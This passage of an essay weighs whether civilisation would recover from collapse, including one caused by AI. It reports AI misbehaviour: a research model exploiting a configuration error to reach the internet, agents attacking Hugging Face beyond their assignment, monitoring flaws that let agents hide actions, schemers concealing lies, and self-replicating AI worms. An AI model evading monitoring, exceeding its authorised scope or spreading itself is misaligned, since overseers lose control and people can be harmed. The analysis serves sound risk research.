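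Survivors would also have better crops than the first farmers, who spent thousands of years turning wild grasses into wheat, rice and maize. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), gives this as one reason to be optimistic about recovery. Seed vaults around the world hold many traditional varieties. The advantage wouldn't last forever, though. Maize can't spread its own seeds, so it would soon disappear wherever people stopped planting it. Seeds saved from many modern hybrids don't reliably produce plants as good as their parents.

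The climate is a more serious obstacle. The leading explanation for why farming began when it did is that it needed a warm and stable climate, so people who faced a much less stable one might not be able to start farming again. The cold of a nuclear winter would probably pass within a decade, but much of the warming from carbon dioxide would last for thousands of years. Survivors could move to cooler regions, though the soil there might be poor.

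A disaster could also destroy crops. Most early agricultural civilisations depended on grasses such as wheat, rice and maize. The main exception was in the Andes, where people could rely on potatoes. A plant disease that wiped out all three grasses would leave survivors with far fewer places to build cities, even if it never infected a human.

### What past disasters show

States have also arisen independently several times, and societies have often recovered from heavy losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population returned to its earlier level within about two centuries. In Hiroshima, one of MacAskill's examples, the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. Some trains and water pumps were working again within days, and the population recovered within about a decade.

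These examples show that people will rebuild after losing family, homes and workplaces. They are weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse, because Hiroshima could get food, materials and engineers from elsewhere in Japan. Recovery can be slow even when the rest of the world is intact. The city of Rome had more than a million people at its height, and after declining in the fifth century it didn't pass that peak until the 1930s.

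Most historical writing uses "collapse" to mean something milder. According to Sabin Roman, in *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. An empire can collapse in that sense while most of its people go on farming the same fields.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge argues that many people were better off after their states fell, because they had escaped rulers who took their crops and labour. After the Roman Empire fell, for example, people in its former lands became taller and healthier. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse, because most people now depend on specialised work and global infrastructure, whereas peasants could get by without an emperor. Modern governments could also use nuclear weapons to fight over what is left.

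Kemp's argument is a strong reason to expect more deaths in a modern collapse, but less clearly a reason to think permanent loss is much more likely. The people who depend least on modern infrastructure would be overrepresented among the survivors, and Rodriguez's estimate for subsistence farmers alone is far above any minimum viable population. These survivors would have a good chance of preserving agriculture, though they might know very little about running a power station.

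In "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield says he thinks it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or that civilisation would never recover, but he doesn't rule out either. He is more concerned about what political and moral systems a recovered world would have.

### Regaining industry

Farming began many times, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That could mean industry needs a rare combination of conditions. Historians have suggested cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture that rewarded invention, among others.

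Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain. This is less worrying than it sounds, because British machines and methods spread around the world so quickly that no other society had time to industrialise on its own. Song dynasty China had already made some progress towards industrialising by the twelfth century, with blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and a huge increase in iron production. Some historians think this progress could have continued if the dynasty hadn't fallen. Others think China lacked something essential, and it is very hard to tell who is right with only one success to study.

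Survivors would know that engines, vaccines and electric light were possible, an advantage that nobody in Britain or China had. Much of the delay the first time came from not knowing what to invent. Survivors would also have broken machines to take apart and millions of tonnes of refined metal above ground.

Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch, shows how simple tools can make better ones. A kiln built from crude bricks can fire stronger bricks for a hotter kiln, which can help produce glass, lime and metal. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Generating electricity requires little more than a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire. During the Second World War, prisoners made radio receivers with rusty razor blades, pencil graphite and cigarette-packet foil.

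The most important early step is to produce more food than farmers need. Good tools, fertiliser and crop rotation could let one farm worker support five other people, who could then become smiths, teachers and chemists. Some materials would be harder to obtain than before. For instance, people have already mined most of the sulphur in accessible volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite by a more difficult chemical process.

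The machinist and the prisoners had grown up in industrial societies and already knew what they were trying to make. Their success shows that the materials are sufficient, but it is weaker evidence that people whose great-grandparents were the last to use a radio could do the same.

### Lost skills

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and books in dry places can last for centuries, so a disaster would be unlikely to destroy every account of how to make soap, smelt iron or prevent cholera. Survivors who understood that germs cause disease would have a large advantage over any earlier farming society, even if they could not make modern medicines.

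People may not be able to use the knowledge that books and ruins preserve. Europeans largely lost the technique of building with concrete until the nineteenth century, even though Roman concrete buildings still stood in the middle of Rome. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, although they had good reason to want them.

Small populations lose skills more easily than large ones. Most apprentices end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a craft survives because a few become better. In a village with 500 apprentice boatbuilders, some will probably surpass their teachers, but in a village with three, perhaps none will, and the next generation will learn from someone less skilled. Books slow this decline, but they can't fully replace practice in crafts such as surgery or precision machining.

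This helps to explain why Hanson and the optimists disagree about books. A manual on making sulphuric acid would be useless to 100 foragers, but it could be very useful to a region with a million farmers and a few thousand craftspeople. Much depends on whether the population could grow before the manuals rotted and the craftspeople died. A group of 80 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, would be much more likely to keep its skills than a group of 80,000. MacAskill considers a disaster that kills 99% of people, leaving about 80 million, and still thinks recovery is likely, though it might take centuries.

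### Industry without easy coal and oil

The best-known reason to doubt a second industrial revolution is that people have already burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. Early British miners dug coal close to the surface, and early American drillers found oil at shallow depths. Much of what remains is deep underground or under the sea, and people need modern machines to extract it. Survivors might therefore be unable to get the fuel to rebuild industry unless they already had industry to make those machines.

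In his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, Dartnell asks how far a society could get without fossil fuels. Water wheels and windmills could drive machinery and generate electricity. People could reach high temperatures with charcoal, which is made by heating wood with very little air. It burns hotter than coal and contains fewer impurities, and Brazil's steel industry still uses it on a large scale. Wood can also fuel vehicles. During the Second World War, many Europeans ran cars on gas from small wood-burning units.

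A society rebuilding without coal would have difficulty getting enough energy from windmills and charcoal. Researchers who fitted a large traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours from it in a year. An average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, and an average American about 90,000, so one such windmill would support little more than one person at a modern European standard of living. Charcoal needs forests, which compete with farms for land. Dartnell concludes that an industrial revolution without coal would be, at the least, very difficult.

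A society could count as having recovered without matching modern consumption. With a tenth of today's energy use, it could still have printing, antibiotics, railways and some electricity. It would also need less new steel than nineteenth-century Britain did, as long as it had old cars and bridges to melt down.

Survivors would also have more fuel per person. The commenter who criticised Rodriguez's 50% case points out that halving the population doubles each survivor's share of the accessible fuel and good farmland. If 99% of people died, each share would be a hundred times larger. The extra fuel helps only if people can reach it, but a few working surface mines could supply a small population for a long time.

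Hanson thinks resource depletion "would probably matter little", because economic growth doesn't seem to depend much on natural resources. That evidence is hard to apply to survivors of a worldwide collapse, because a modern country with no coal can buy it from abroad, and survivors might have nobody to buy it from.

The greater danger may be that industry grows too slowly. If food production rises by 0.5% a year and the population by 1%, there is less food per person each year, and fewer people can leave farming to build machines. Earlier societies spent thousands of years in roughly this condition, and coal helped Britain escape it. Even if industry remained technically possible, expensive energy could keep a society in this condition for a very long time. MacAskill sees this as another reason to stop burning coal, since any coal left near the surface would be available in an emergency.

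### If civilisation collapses more than once

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each collapse would leave the next civilisation with fewer easy-to-reach resources. It compares resources to apples on a tree. People eat the lowest apples first and build ladders to reach the rest. If they lose the ladders, they have to build new ones without the low apples to live on.

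If the chance of recovery were 90% after the first collapse, 75% after the second and 50% after the third, the chance of recovering all three times would be only about 34%. With a 90% chance each time, it would be about 73%. Someone could therefore be optimistic about recovery from a single collapse but still pessimistic about recovery from repeated ones.

A reader of the essay objected that people who had rebuilt advanced technology would be fine. For example, a society that had learned to live on sunlight, wind and recycled metal would have less need of easily mined coal to recover from a second collapse. The objection is reasonable, but solar panels and wind turbines wear out, and the second collapse could destroy the ability to replace them.

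Another post, *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, treats the struggle for survival, the pre-industrial period, the industrial period and later stages as separate states, and allows civilisation to move backwards as well as forwards. This is more realistic than treating recovery as a single event. But both works define success as spreading to other stars, which is a much higher standard than rebuilding a technological civilisation on Earth. Even if their conclusions about that goal are right, recovery on Earth could still be quite likely.

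### The risk of a slow recovery

A slow recovery would leave survivors exposed for longer to natural disasters that could kill them all. The length of the recovery depends greatly on population growth. Hanson estimates that past farming populations doubled about every thousand years. At that rate, 10,000 people would need nearly 17,000 years to become a billion. At 1% a year, which knowledge of hygiene and good crops might allow, they would need fewer than 1,200 years. Hanson expects humanity to return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years once survivors could match the growth of early farmers.

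In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate how high the natural risk over such periods could be, based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction had been as high as 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so they conclude that the true risk is almost certainly lower. The annual risk is probably also below 1 in 87,000, because at that level the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in ten.

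If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of extinction within *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The two ceilings then give the following results:

| Length of recovery | With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 | With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 51% | 11% |
| 20,000 years | 76% | 21% |

The figures in this table are upper bounds, so the chance that a 10,000-year recovery would end in extinction could be far below 51%. A species with an annual risk of 1 in 10 million would very probably also have survived for 200,000 years, so the record rules out high risks but doesn't distinguish a low risk from an extremely low one. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, which lowers the upper bound over 10,000 years to about 1%.

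Only people whose ancestors survived can make this calculation, which could bias it toward too low a risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how large this bias might be. When they assumed that the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, the strictest ceiling on the risk rose by a factor of only about 1.2. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived to develop science would typically have done so early, and would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe if science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers find implausible.

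The ceilings may apply better to survivors of a collapse than to people today, because early humans were also few and had simple tools. But the ceilings cover only natural dangers that are no worse than those early humans faced. Survivors crowded into one habitable region would be more vulnerable to a volcano or a drought than ancestors spread across a continent.

Within those limits, a slow recovery by itself adds fairly little to *c*, because humanity probably has time to recover if recovery is possible at all. The more important risk is that civilisation stays at a low level indefinitely, because then even a tiny annual chance of extinction will eventually lead to extinction.

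### When AI caused the collapse

Research on recovery is mostly about collapses caused by a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid. An AI disaster could leave survivors better off than these would. An agent that disabled power grids, for example, might do little direct damage to factories, farmland or the climate, as in Rodriguez's 50% case. But a society with AI systems capable of such harm would probably also rely on them for much of its work, which could make recovery harder.

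Suppose AI has run a city's water supply for 30 years. The engineers who once adjusted the pumps and chemicals by hand have retired, and the current staff have only ever supervised the software. When the software stops, the pumps are undamaged, but the staff don't know how to operate them. They might work it out in a few weeks if they had good manuals. Meanwhile, people would drink dirty water, and the same problem could affect the power station, the hospital and the port.

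Automation would probably do the least harm to the first step of recovery, because the subsistence farmers in Rodriguez's estimate don't depend on AI to plant cassava or keep goats. Fewer people would have those skills if the farmers' children moved to cities or came to depend on automated farms. The danger is greater for regaining industry, which needs chemists, machinists and electrical engineers. If AI had done most of their work for a generation, far fewer people might be able to teach those skills, even if the disaster killed relatively few.

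Knowledge could also be harder to reach. Without electricity, survivors could still read printed repair manuals, but not instructions stored only in a data centre. If people became used to asking an AI system whenever a machine broke, companies might stop printing manuals, and the newest machines would then be the hardest to repair. Some machines might also not start without authorisation from a remote server. For both reasons, survivors might find a tractor from 1980 more useful than one built in the year of the disaster.

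Shared AI systems could also make the initial collapse more widespread. Rodriguez cites an experiment by Elga in which participants managed power supplies for ten cities. When they could move spare power between cities, they kept smaller reserves, and total failure was 35 times more likely in simulations. Countries that relied on the same AI model could have a similar problem, because one fault could affect all of them at once and leave nobody able to help. Once the systems had stopped, however, what happened to one group of survivors would again have little effect on the others.

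AI could also speed up recovery. A small language model can run offline on an ordinary computer powered by a solar panel, and it could explain how to build a kiln or treat cholera to someone who would struggle to find the right book. It would be useful only until the computer broke, since making new chips would be one of the last industrial skills to return. Its answers might also contain mistakes that a beginner couldn't recognise. People who had just lived through an AI disaster might refuse to use it, or might use it because they had no better source of help.

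Nobody has measured how large these effects would be, and they would change over time. If an AI disaster happened soon, many people would still remember how to do the work that machines had taken over. After 50 years of automation, almost nobody might. The same accident could therefore have a higher non-recovery probability, *r*, if it happened later, unless people deliberately maintained their skills. Utilities could print their manuals and have staff regularly run equipment by hand, which would take far less work than rediscovering how it worked after a collapse.

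## Whether the survivors would correct course

A civilisation that regains industry will eventually be able to build advanced AI again. If the survivors have learned nothing from the disaster, they could repeat it. They could also rebuild under a government or a set of values that ruins the future in another way. If *p*₄ is the chance that a rebuilt civilisation avoids these outcomes, then the chance that survivors never recover becomes:

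*c* = 1 − *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

The recovery argument assumes that *p*₄, the chance that survivors would correct course, is high because they can find out what went wrong and fix it. With invented chances of 99%, 95% and 80% for survival, farming and industry, including a *p*₄ of 90% raises *c*, the chance that the catastrophe is permanent, from about 25% to about 32%.

### The case that people would learn

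Carlsmith gives several reasons for optimism, although he was writing about AI systems that seek power and about failures that come before any catastrophe. He uses "warning shots" to mean misbehaviour that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems. Weak systems are easier to correct, and they are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. Early warning shots are the most useful because they leave researchers more time before systems become much more capable.

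Carlsmith also expects serious incidents to start "corrective feedback loops". If an AI system stole money or seized control of infrastructure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign agreements. A frightening enough failure could lead to measures that normally seem out of the question, such as a worldwide ban on some automated systems. There are precedents for such restraint. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

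A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a much stronger warning than any nuclear accident. Survivors might also have more time to respond, because after a collapse it could take decades or centuries before anyone could make advanced computer chips again. That delay could ease Carlsmith's worry that AI could improve so quickly that people have little chance to act on what they learn.

A strong reaction could still be unwise. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good. Survivors of an AI disaster might similarly ban useful, harmless software without addressing the actual cause.

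### Why a warning might not be enough

Carlsmith thinks relying on warning shots would be overoptimistic. People can recognise a problem without solving it, and some apparent solutions, such as penalising a model for the lies developers catch, may only teach it to hide its lies better.

More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings even if nobody has made them safer, because they are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Developers could then conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they weren't clever enough. This is more of a worry with schemers than with agents that care only about their current task.

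Even if everyone knew that a system was dangerous, somebody might use it for profit or military advantage. Safety measures can cost money or make a system less capable, a disadvantage that researchers call an "alignment tax". A company that adopts these measures may lose to one that doesn't, unless both agree to adopt them.

Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Climate change was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He accepts that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace to its source, which should make it easier to act on.

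Competition could be fiercer after a collapse. Suppose three rival states emerge, all of which remember what AI did. The first to rebuild it could gain better medicines, harvests and weapons, so each would be tempted to break a ban if it suspected the others of cheating. But a chip factory would be hard to hide in a world with very little industry, so inspectors might enforce a ban more easily than they could today.

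The survivors would also have to agree on the cause. If power grids failed across several continents, some people might blame the AI agent, while others blamed foreign sabotage or the managers who gave the agent access. These explanations call for different remedies, and the records that could settle the argument might be in data centres that no longer had power.

### How companies and governments responded in 2026

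The AI incidents of 2026 are a small test of whether people correct course. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that on 1 October OpenAI resumed internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI now bars internet access while it trains its most advanced models.

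This change makes it harder for an agent to reach other people's computers but doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. It is also unclear how well the other fixes work. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

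OpenAI's tests also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Someone had already corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but no new version came out at the time. Even a simple correction can take months to reach the people who need it.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses as they called for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Holding back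 a product is stronger evidence of correction than a short pause in training, because the company gives up sales to rivals that may not do the same.

The US government has investigated AI companies but not yet punished any. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, made public an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the demands to growing public concern about the most advanced models. A federal task force has also ordered AI companies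 to report safety incidents immediately, which could shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case.

Officials and investigators already disagree about the cause. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that reviews of the records showed AI systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. Both accounts may be partly right, since OpenAI did tell the agents to pass a test, but nobody told them to attack another company. If bad instructions caused the harm, regulators can hold companies responsible for giving better ones. If the agents ignored the limits of their instructions, developers also have to change how they train agents.

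ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that influential figures in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to win rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. Survivors of a larger disaster could be just as suspicious of the experts they needed, especially if those experts had worked for the company responsible.

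The main political response so far is a voluntary accord that the White House reached with six technology companies in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the accord has four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering making it binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the first deadlines, which the two sides set on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

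These responses are fairly encouraging, considering that the known harm was small. Within five months of the break-in at Hugging Face, companies had changed how they train their models and the government had begun asking for evidence. But companies could reverse most of these changes, and work on more powerful systems continues.

The incidents also left people with everything they needed to respond. Investigators had the agents' records, companies had engineers to repair the flaws, and the FTC had lawyers to send demands. A worldwide collapse could destroy all of this. Larger disasters give people stronger reasons to change course but fewer means to do it well, so correction may be most likely after a disaster that frightens every government but leaves most of them functioning.

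### Beckstead's case for lasting harm

Survivors could be left with a worse world even if they fully understood the disaster. Nick Beckstead made this case in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), when he was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grant-making group. He argued that people who care about the very long-term future should try to prevent not only extinction but also catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people.

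He began with how unusual the last few centuries have been. They brought industry, modern science, democracy and the abolition of slavery, and nobody fully understands why. One historian he consulted, David Christian, thought some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Another, Joel Mokyr, thought industrialisation required an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would ever have developed computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed that culture could end technological progress even if many people and books survived.

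Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. If the sapling loses 40% of its branches and survives, the owner can't be confident that it will grow into a great redwood. Past disasters offer limited reassurance. The world wars and the 1918 influenza killed too small a share of humanity to be a good test. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress that a modern disaster might interrupt.

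Beckstead guesses that humanity would be significantly more likely than not to recover from a global catastrophe, and his conclusion doesn't require recovery to be unlikely. Suppose that a global catastrophe is 20 times as likely as extinction, and that humanity has a 5% chance of never fully recovering from one. The two dangers would then contribute equally to the total risk of permanent loss (20 × 5% = 1). He thinks their contributions are roughly comparable for most hazards. AI is his main possible exception, because he thinks it could be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe.

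Much of this argument depends on ignorance about what sustains progress. If nobody knows, nobody can be sure that progress would survive a disaster, but it is also hard to say that progress is fragile. This is a good reason not to treat *r* as zero, but a much weaker reason to think it is high. A stronger conclusion would require an explanation of how the harm would last.

### Emergency rule that doesn't end

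Beckstead raises the possibility that an authoritarian regime could take hold while the world was weak, and then use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Governments would have good reasons to take special powers after a disaster, such as the need to ration food, control the spread of disease and shut down dangerous computers, but they might never give those powers back.

History has examples of both outcomes. Britain postponed general elections during the Second World War but held one in July 1945, which the wartime prime minister lost. In Germany, the Nazi government used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to suspend basic civil liberties, and it never restored them.

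The Nazi regime lasted only 12 years because other countries defeated it. Rulers also lose power when they die, when their allies turn on them or when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A permanent regime would have to prevent all of this. If it controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. If AI did the work of police, soldiers and officials, far fewer people would be in a position to disobey.

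An AI disaster would give such a regime an unusually good excuse to keep AI for its own security forces and ban it everywhere else, since it could argue that AI was too dangerous for anyone else to have. Many survivors might support the ban, and it could even prevent another accident. Correcting course could therefore help cause a different kind of permanent loss. An agreement that let several states inspect each other would carry less of this risk than a monopoly.

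Soon after a complete collapse, any government would struggle to rule the world because it would lack the necessary communications and computers. Permanent rule is more plausible after a disaster that leaves most industry intact, or long after a collapse, once industry has recovered. In either case, the survivors would be opposing other humans, and the AI that caused the disaster might no longer exist.

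### Worse values and less cooperation

A disaster could also change which values become dominant. Beckstead points out that some societies reinforce openness, tolerance and equality, while others might reinforce very different values. If a disaster damaged open societies most, authoritarian ones would gain relative power. In a closely connected world, a single culture might then spread everywhere and become very hard to replace.

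States might also trust each other less. Beckstead gives the example of the Soviet Union, which employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A similar programme with more advanced biology could do far more harm, and humanity might already be weakened. In a comment on Beckstead's essay, Colin Rust added that crises tend to cluster. The First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War.

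Rust also offered the Black Death as a counterexample. Historians usually say it improved life for the surviving peasants of Western Europe. Workers were scarce, so wages rose, people could move to find better work, and serfdom largely disappeared. Beckstead replied that an event more than six centuries ago may reveal little about the modern world.

AI is a more specific reason to doubt the comparison. The peasants gained because landowners had no substitute for their labour. If a disaster killed many workers but left AI systems and robots running, employers could replace the dead with machines, and the survivors might gain much less.

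### A second attempt at advanced AI

Beckstead thinks a superintelligence would be significantly more likely to be misaligned if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it in a violent world, under an authoritarian regime. He doubts that a collapse would lower the risk by giving humanity more time to mature before it faced the problem again, because it is hard to know decades in advance what preparation a technology will need. He thinks the quality of the people and institutions in charge when the technology arrives is more reliably important.

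Beckstead also doubts that people learn general lessons from warnings. The 1918 influenza made people think about pandemics, but it did much less to prepare them for nuclear weapons. A reader, Soeren Mindermann, suggested that a disaster caused by a failure to coordinate might help societies coordinate on other problems. Beckstead replied that coordination failures have played a major part in many wars, but that those wars seem to have done little to help countries cooperate on climate change.

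A narrow lesson could be enough if the next danger were very similar, but two AI disasters could differ a lot. Survivors of a power failure caused by AI might keep AI out of the grid and then give it control of biological laboratories. They would be safer if they learned the broader lesson that an agent can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that looks harmless.

Ord's concept of an existential risk factor is useful here. In *The Precipice*, he uses the term for something that increases the total existential risk even if it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe by itself. A war between great powers is his leading example, since it could make countries less cautious with dangerous technologies. If *R*₀ is the risk of permanent loss without the disaster, and *R*₁ is the risk once it has happened, then the disaster adds:

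*R*₁ − *R*₀

Humanity faces some risk from advanced AI even without a disaster, so the risk on a second attempt has to be compared with that baseline. If the risk were 10% without a disaster and 15% on a second attempt, the disaster would add five percentage points. If survivors became so careful that the risk fell to 6%, the disaster would reduce it by four points, though it would still have killed an enormous number of people. Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Beckstead's argument is a reason to expect an increase, while the feedback loops Carlsmith describes are the best reason to expect a reduction.

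Carlsmith also describes how one AI failure could cause another. If other systems disrupt civilisation badly enough, a schemer that has been behaving well may decide it no longer needs to cooperate. A reckless agent's accident could therefore give a power-seeking system an opportunity to take power, even if the two systems had no connection.

### Software that keeps copying itself

Carlsmith notes that an AI system could be very hard to eradicate once it had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. In an extreme case, people might have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer. Survivors who wanted to restore computing could face a similar problem, because copies on old machines might infect each new network.

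In October 2026 Anthropic published research on whether an AI model could spread like a computer worm, a harmful program that moves between machines without human help. The researchers tested parts of the process separately, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* in Tom's Hardware. A small model could set up the software needed to run AI on most types of hardware they tried. In a simplified test, a very large model could direct the spread between a few simulated devices that the researchers had deliberately left exposed.

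The large model ran elsewhere during the test and installed a much smaller model on the devices, so it wasn't copying itself. None of the other models tested could complete the process without its help. The experiment therefore did not show that a small model can spread across household devices on its own, and the models that could direct the process were too large to fit on those devices.

CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that Anthropic thinks small models could gain this ability by the end of the year, and that there would be no central point from which to switch them off. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes the company's advice to prepare for a world in which such programs "are here to stay".

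That forecast warrants caution. According to ETV Bharat, the researchers said they had made a rough estimate of how fast and how far such software could spread, because they based it on one type of device and one past network of hijacked machines. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, noted that nobody had independently verified the work. He thought people using AI to improve their own hacking were currently a bigger threat.

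Even a successful AI worm probably couldn't permanently prevent survivors from restoring computing. It needs working machines and electricity, so most copies would stop soon after a complete collapse. Copies in storage would do nothing until someone switched on the machine. Survivors could erase the storage, use old computers that had never been online, or build new networks separate from the infected ones. These precautions might delay them by years, but people built useful computers long before the internet existed.

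The problem could last longer after a smaller disaster. If hospitals, banks and power companies still depended on infected machines, governments might be unwilling to switch them all off. Carlsmith considers cases in which people can't remove a misaligned system and end up sharing power with it. He suspects this arrangement would be unstable if the system had long-term goals, which copies of a reckless agent might lack. But if the copies changed as they spread, those hardest to remove would become more common, even if none of them was trying to survive.

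### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a permanent loss that involves neither a sudden disaster nor an AI system that plans to seize control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because these systems depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on workers for taxes has a practical reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

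AI could remove that reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to work roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, and companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't.
2. People stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, which makes companies depend on AI even more.
3. Workers earn a smaller share of income, so businesses have less reason to produce what they want.
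4. Governments raise more of their money from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

People might live comfortably, and could even become richer, while controlling less and less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

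Gradual disempowerment could be permanent even if nobody were trying to make it permanent, because competition blocks repair. A company that rehired people would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that restricted AI might fall behind its neighbours. The rivals would want profit and the neighbours would want security, but none of them would need to want humanity to lose control. This challenges the recovery argument, which treats the lack of an opponent as a reason to expect repair.

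New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so workers could move to more complex ones, whereas AI might replace people in nearly all intellectual work. If the economy still needed people for some essential jobs, though, they would keep some bargaining power, and governments would still have a reason to look after them.

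Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would need governments and culture to protect their economic power, and the same process would be weakening both. This reply is more convincing late in the process than early on, when people would still have votes and most of the wealth. Governments have restricted profitable industries before, but in this case they would have to act while AI was making many of their citizens richer and before the harm was obvious.

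AI that faithfully served its users might also help, because millions of people could ask their own systems to explain what was happening and help them negotiate a solution. Kulveit and colleagues don't think making individual systems obedient would be enough. An obedient AI working for a company would help it compete, including by replacing its staff. It could also help companies and countries write and enforce an agreement not to do so, and it is hard to predict which use would matter more.

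The claim that the loss would be permanent is the least certain part of the argument. Competition explains why reversing course would require large sacrifices, but countries sometimes accept such sacrifices when they all agree to share them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss effectively irreversible because people would eventually have too little wealth and influence to make such an agreement matter. That is plausible if disempowerment becomes nearly complete, but if it stopped halfway, people might still recover what they had lost.

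A disaster caused by a reckless agent could interrupt this process or speed it up. If it destroyed the data centres, the economy would need human workers again, and they would regain much of their influence. If it killed many people but left the machines intact, survivors short of doctors and engineers would have good reason to hand more work to AI. By the time the population had recovered, companies and governments might no longer need to give that work back to people.

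## How much weight these risks deserve against takeover

Comparing a reckless agent's disaster with a takeover requires two numbers for the disaster: how likely it is, and how likely it is to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show how these fit into the total risk. In simpler letters than theirs, the sum is:

existential risk = *P* × *r* + *N*

*P* is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *r* is the chance that civilisation never recovers from it. *N* is the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment comes under *N*, because people could permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe.

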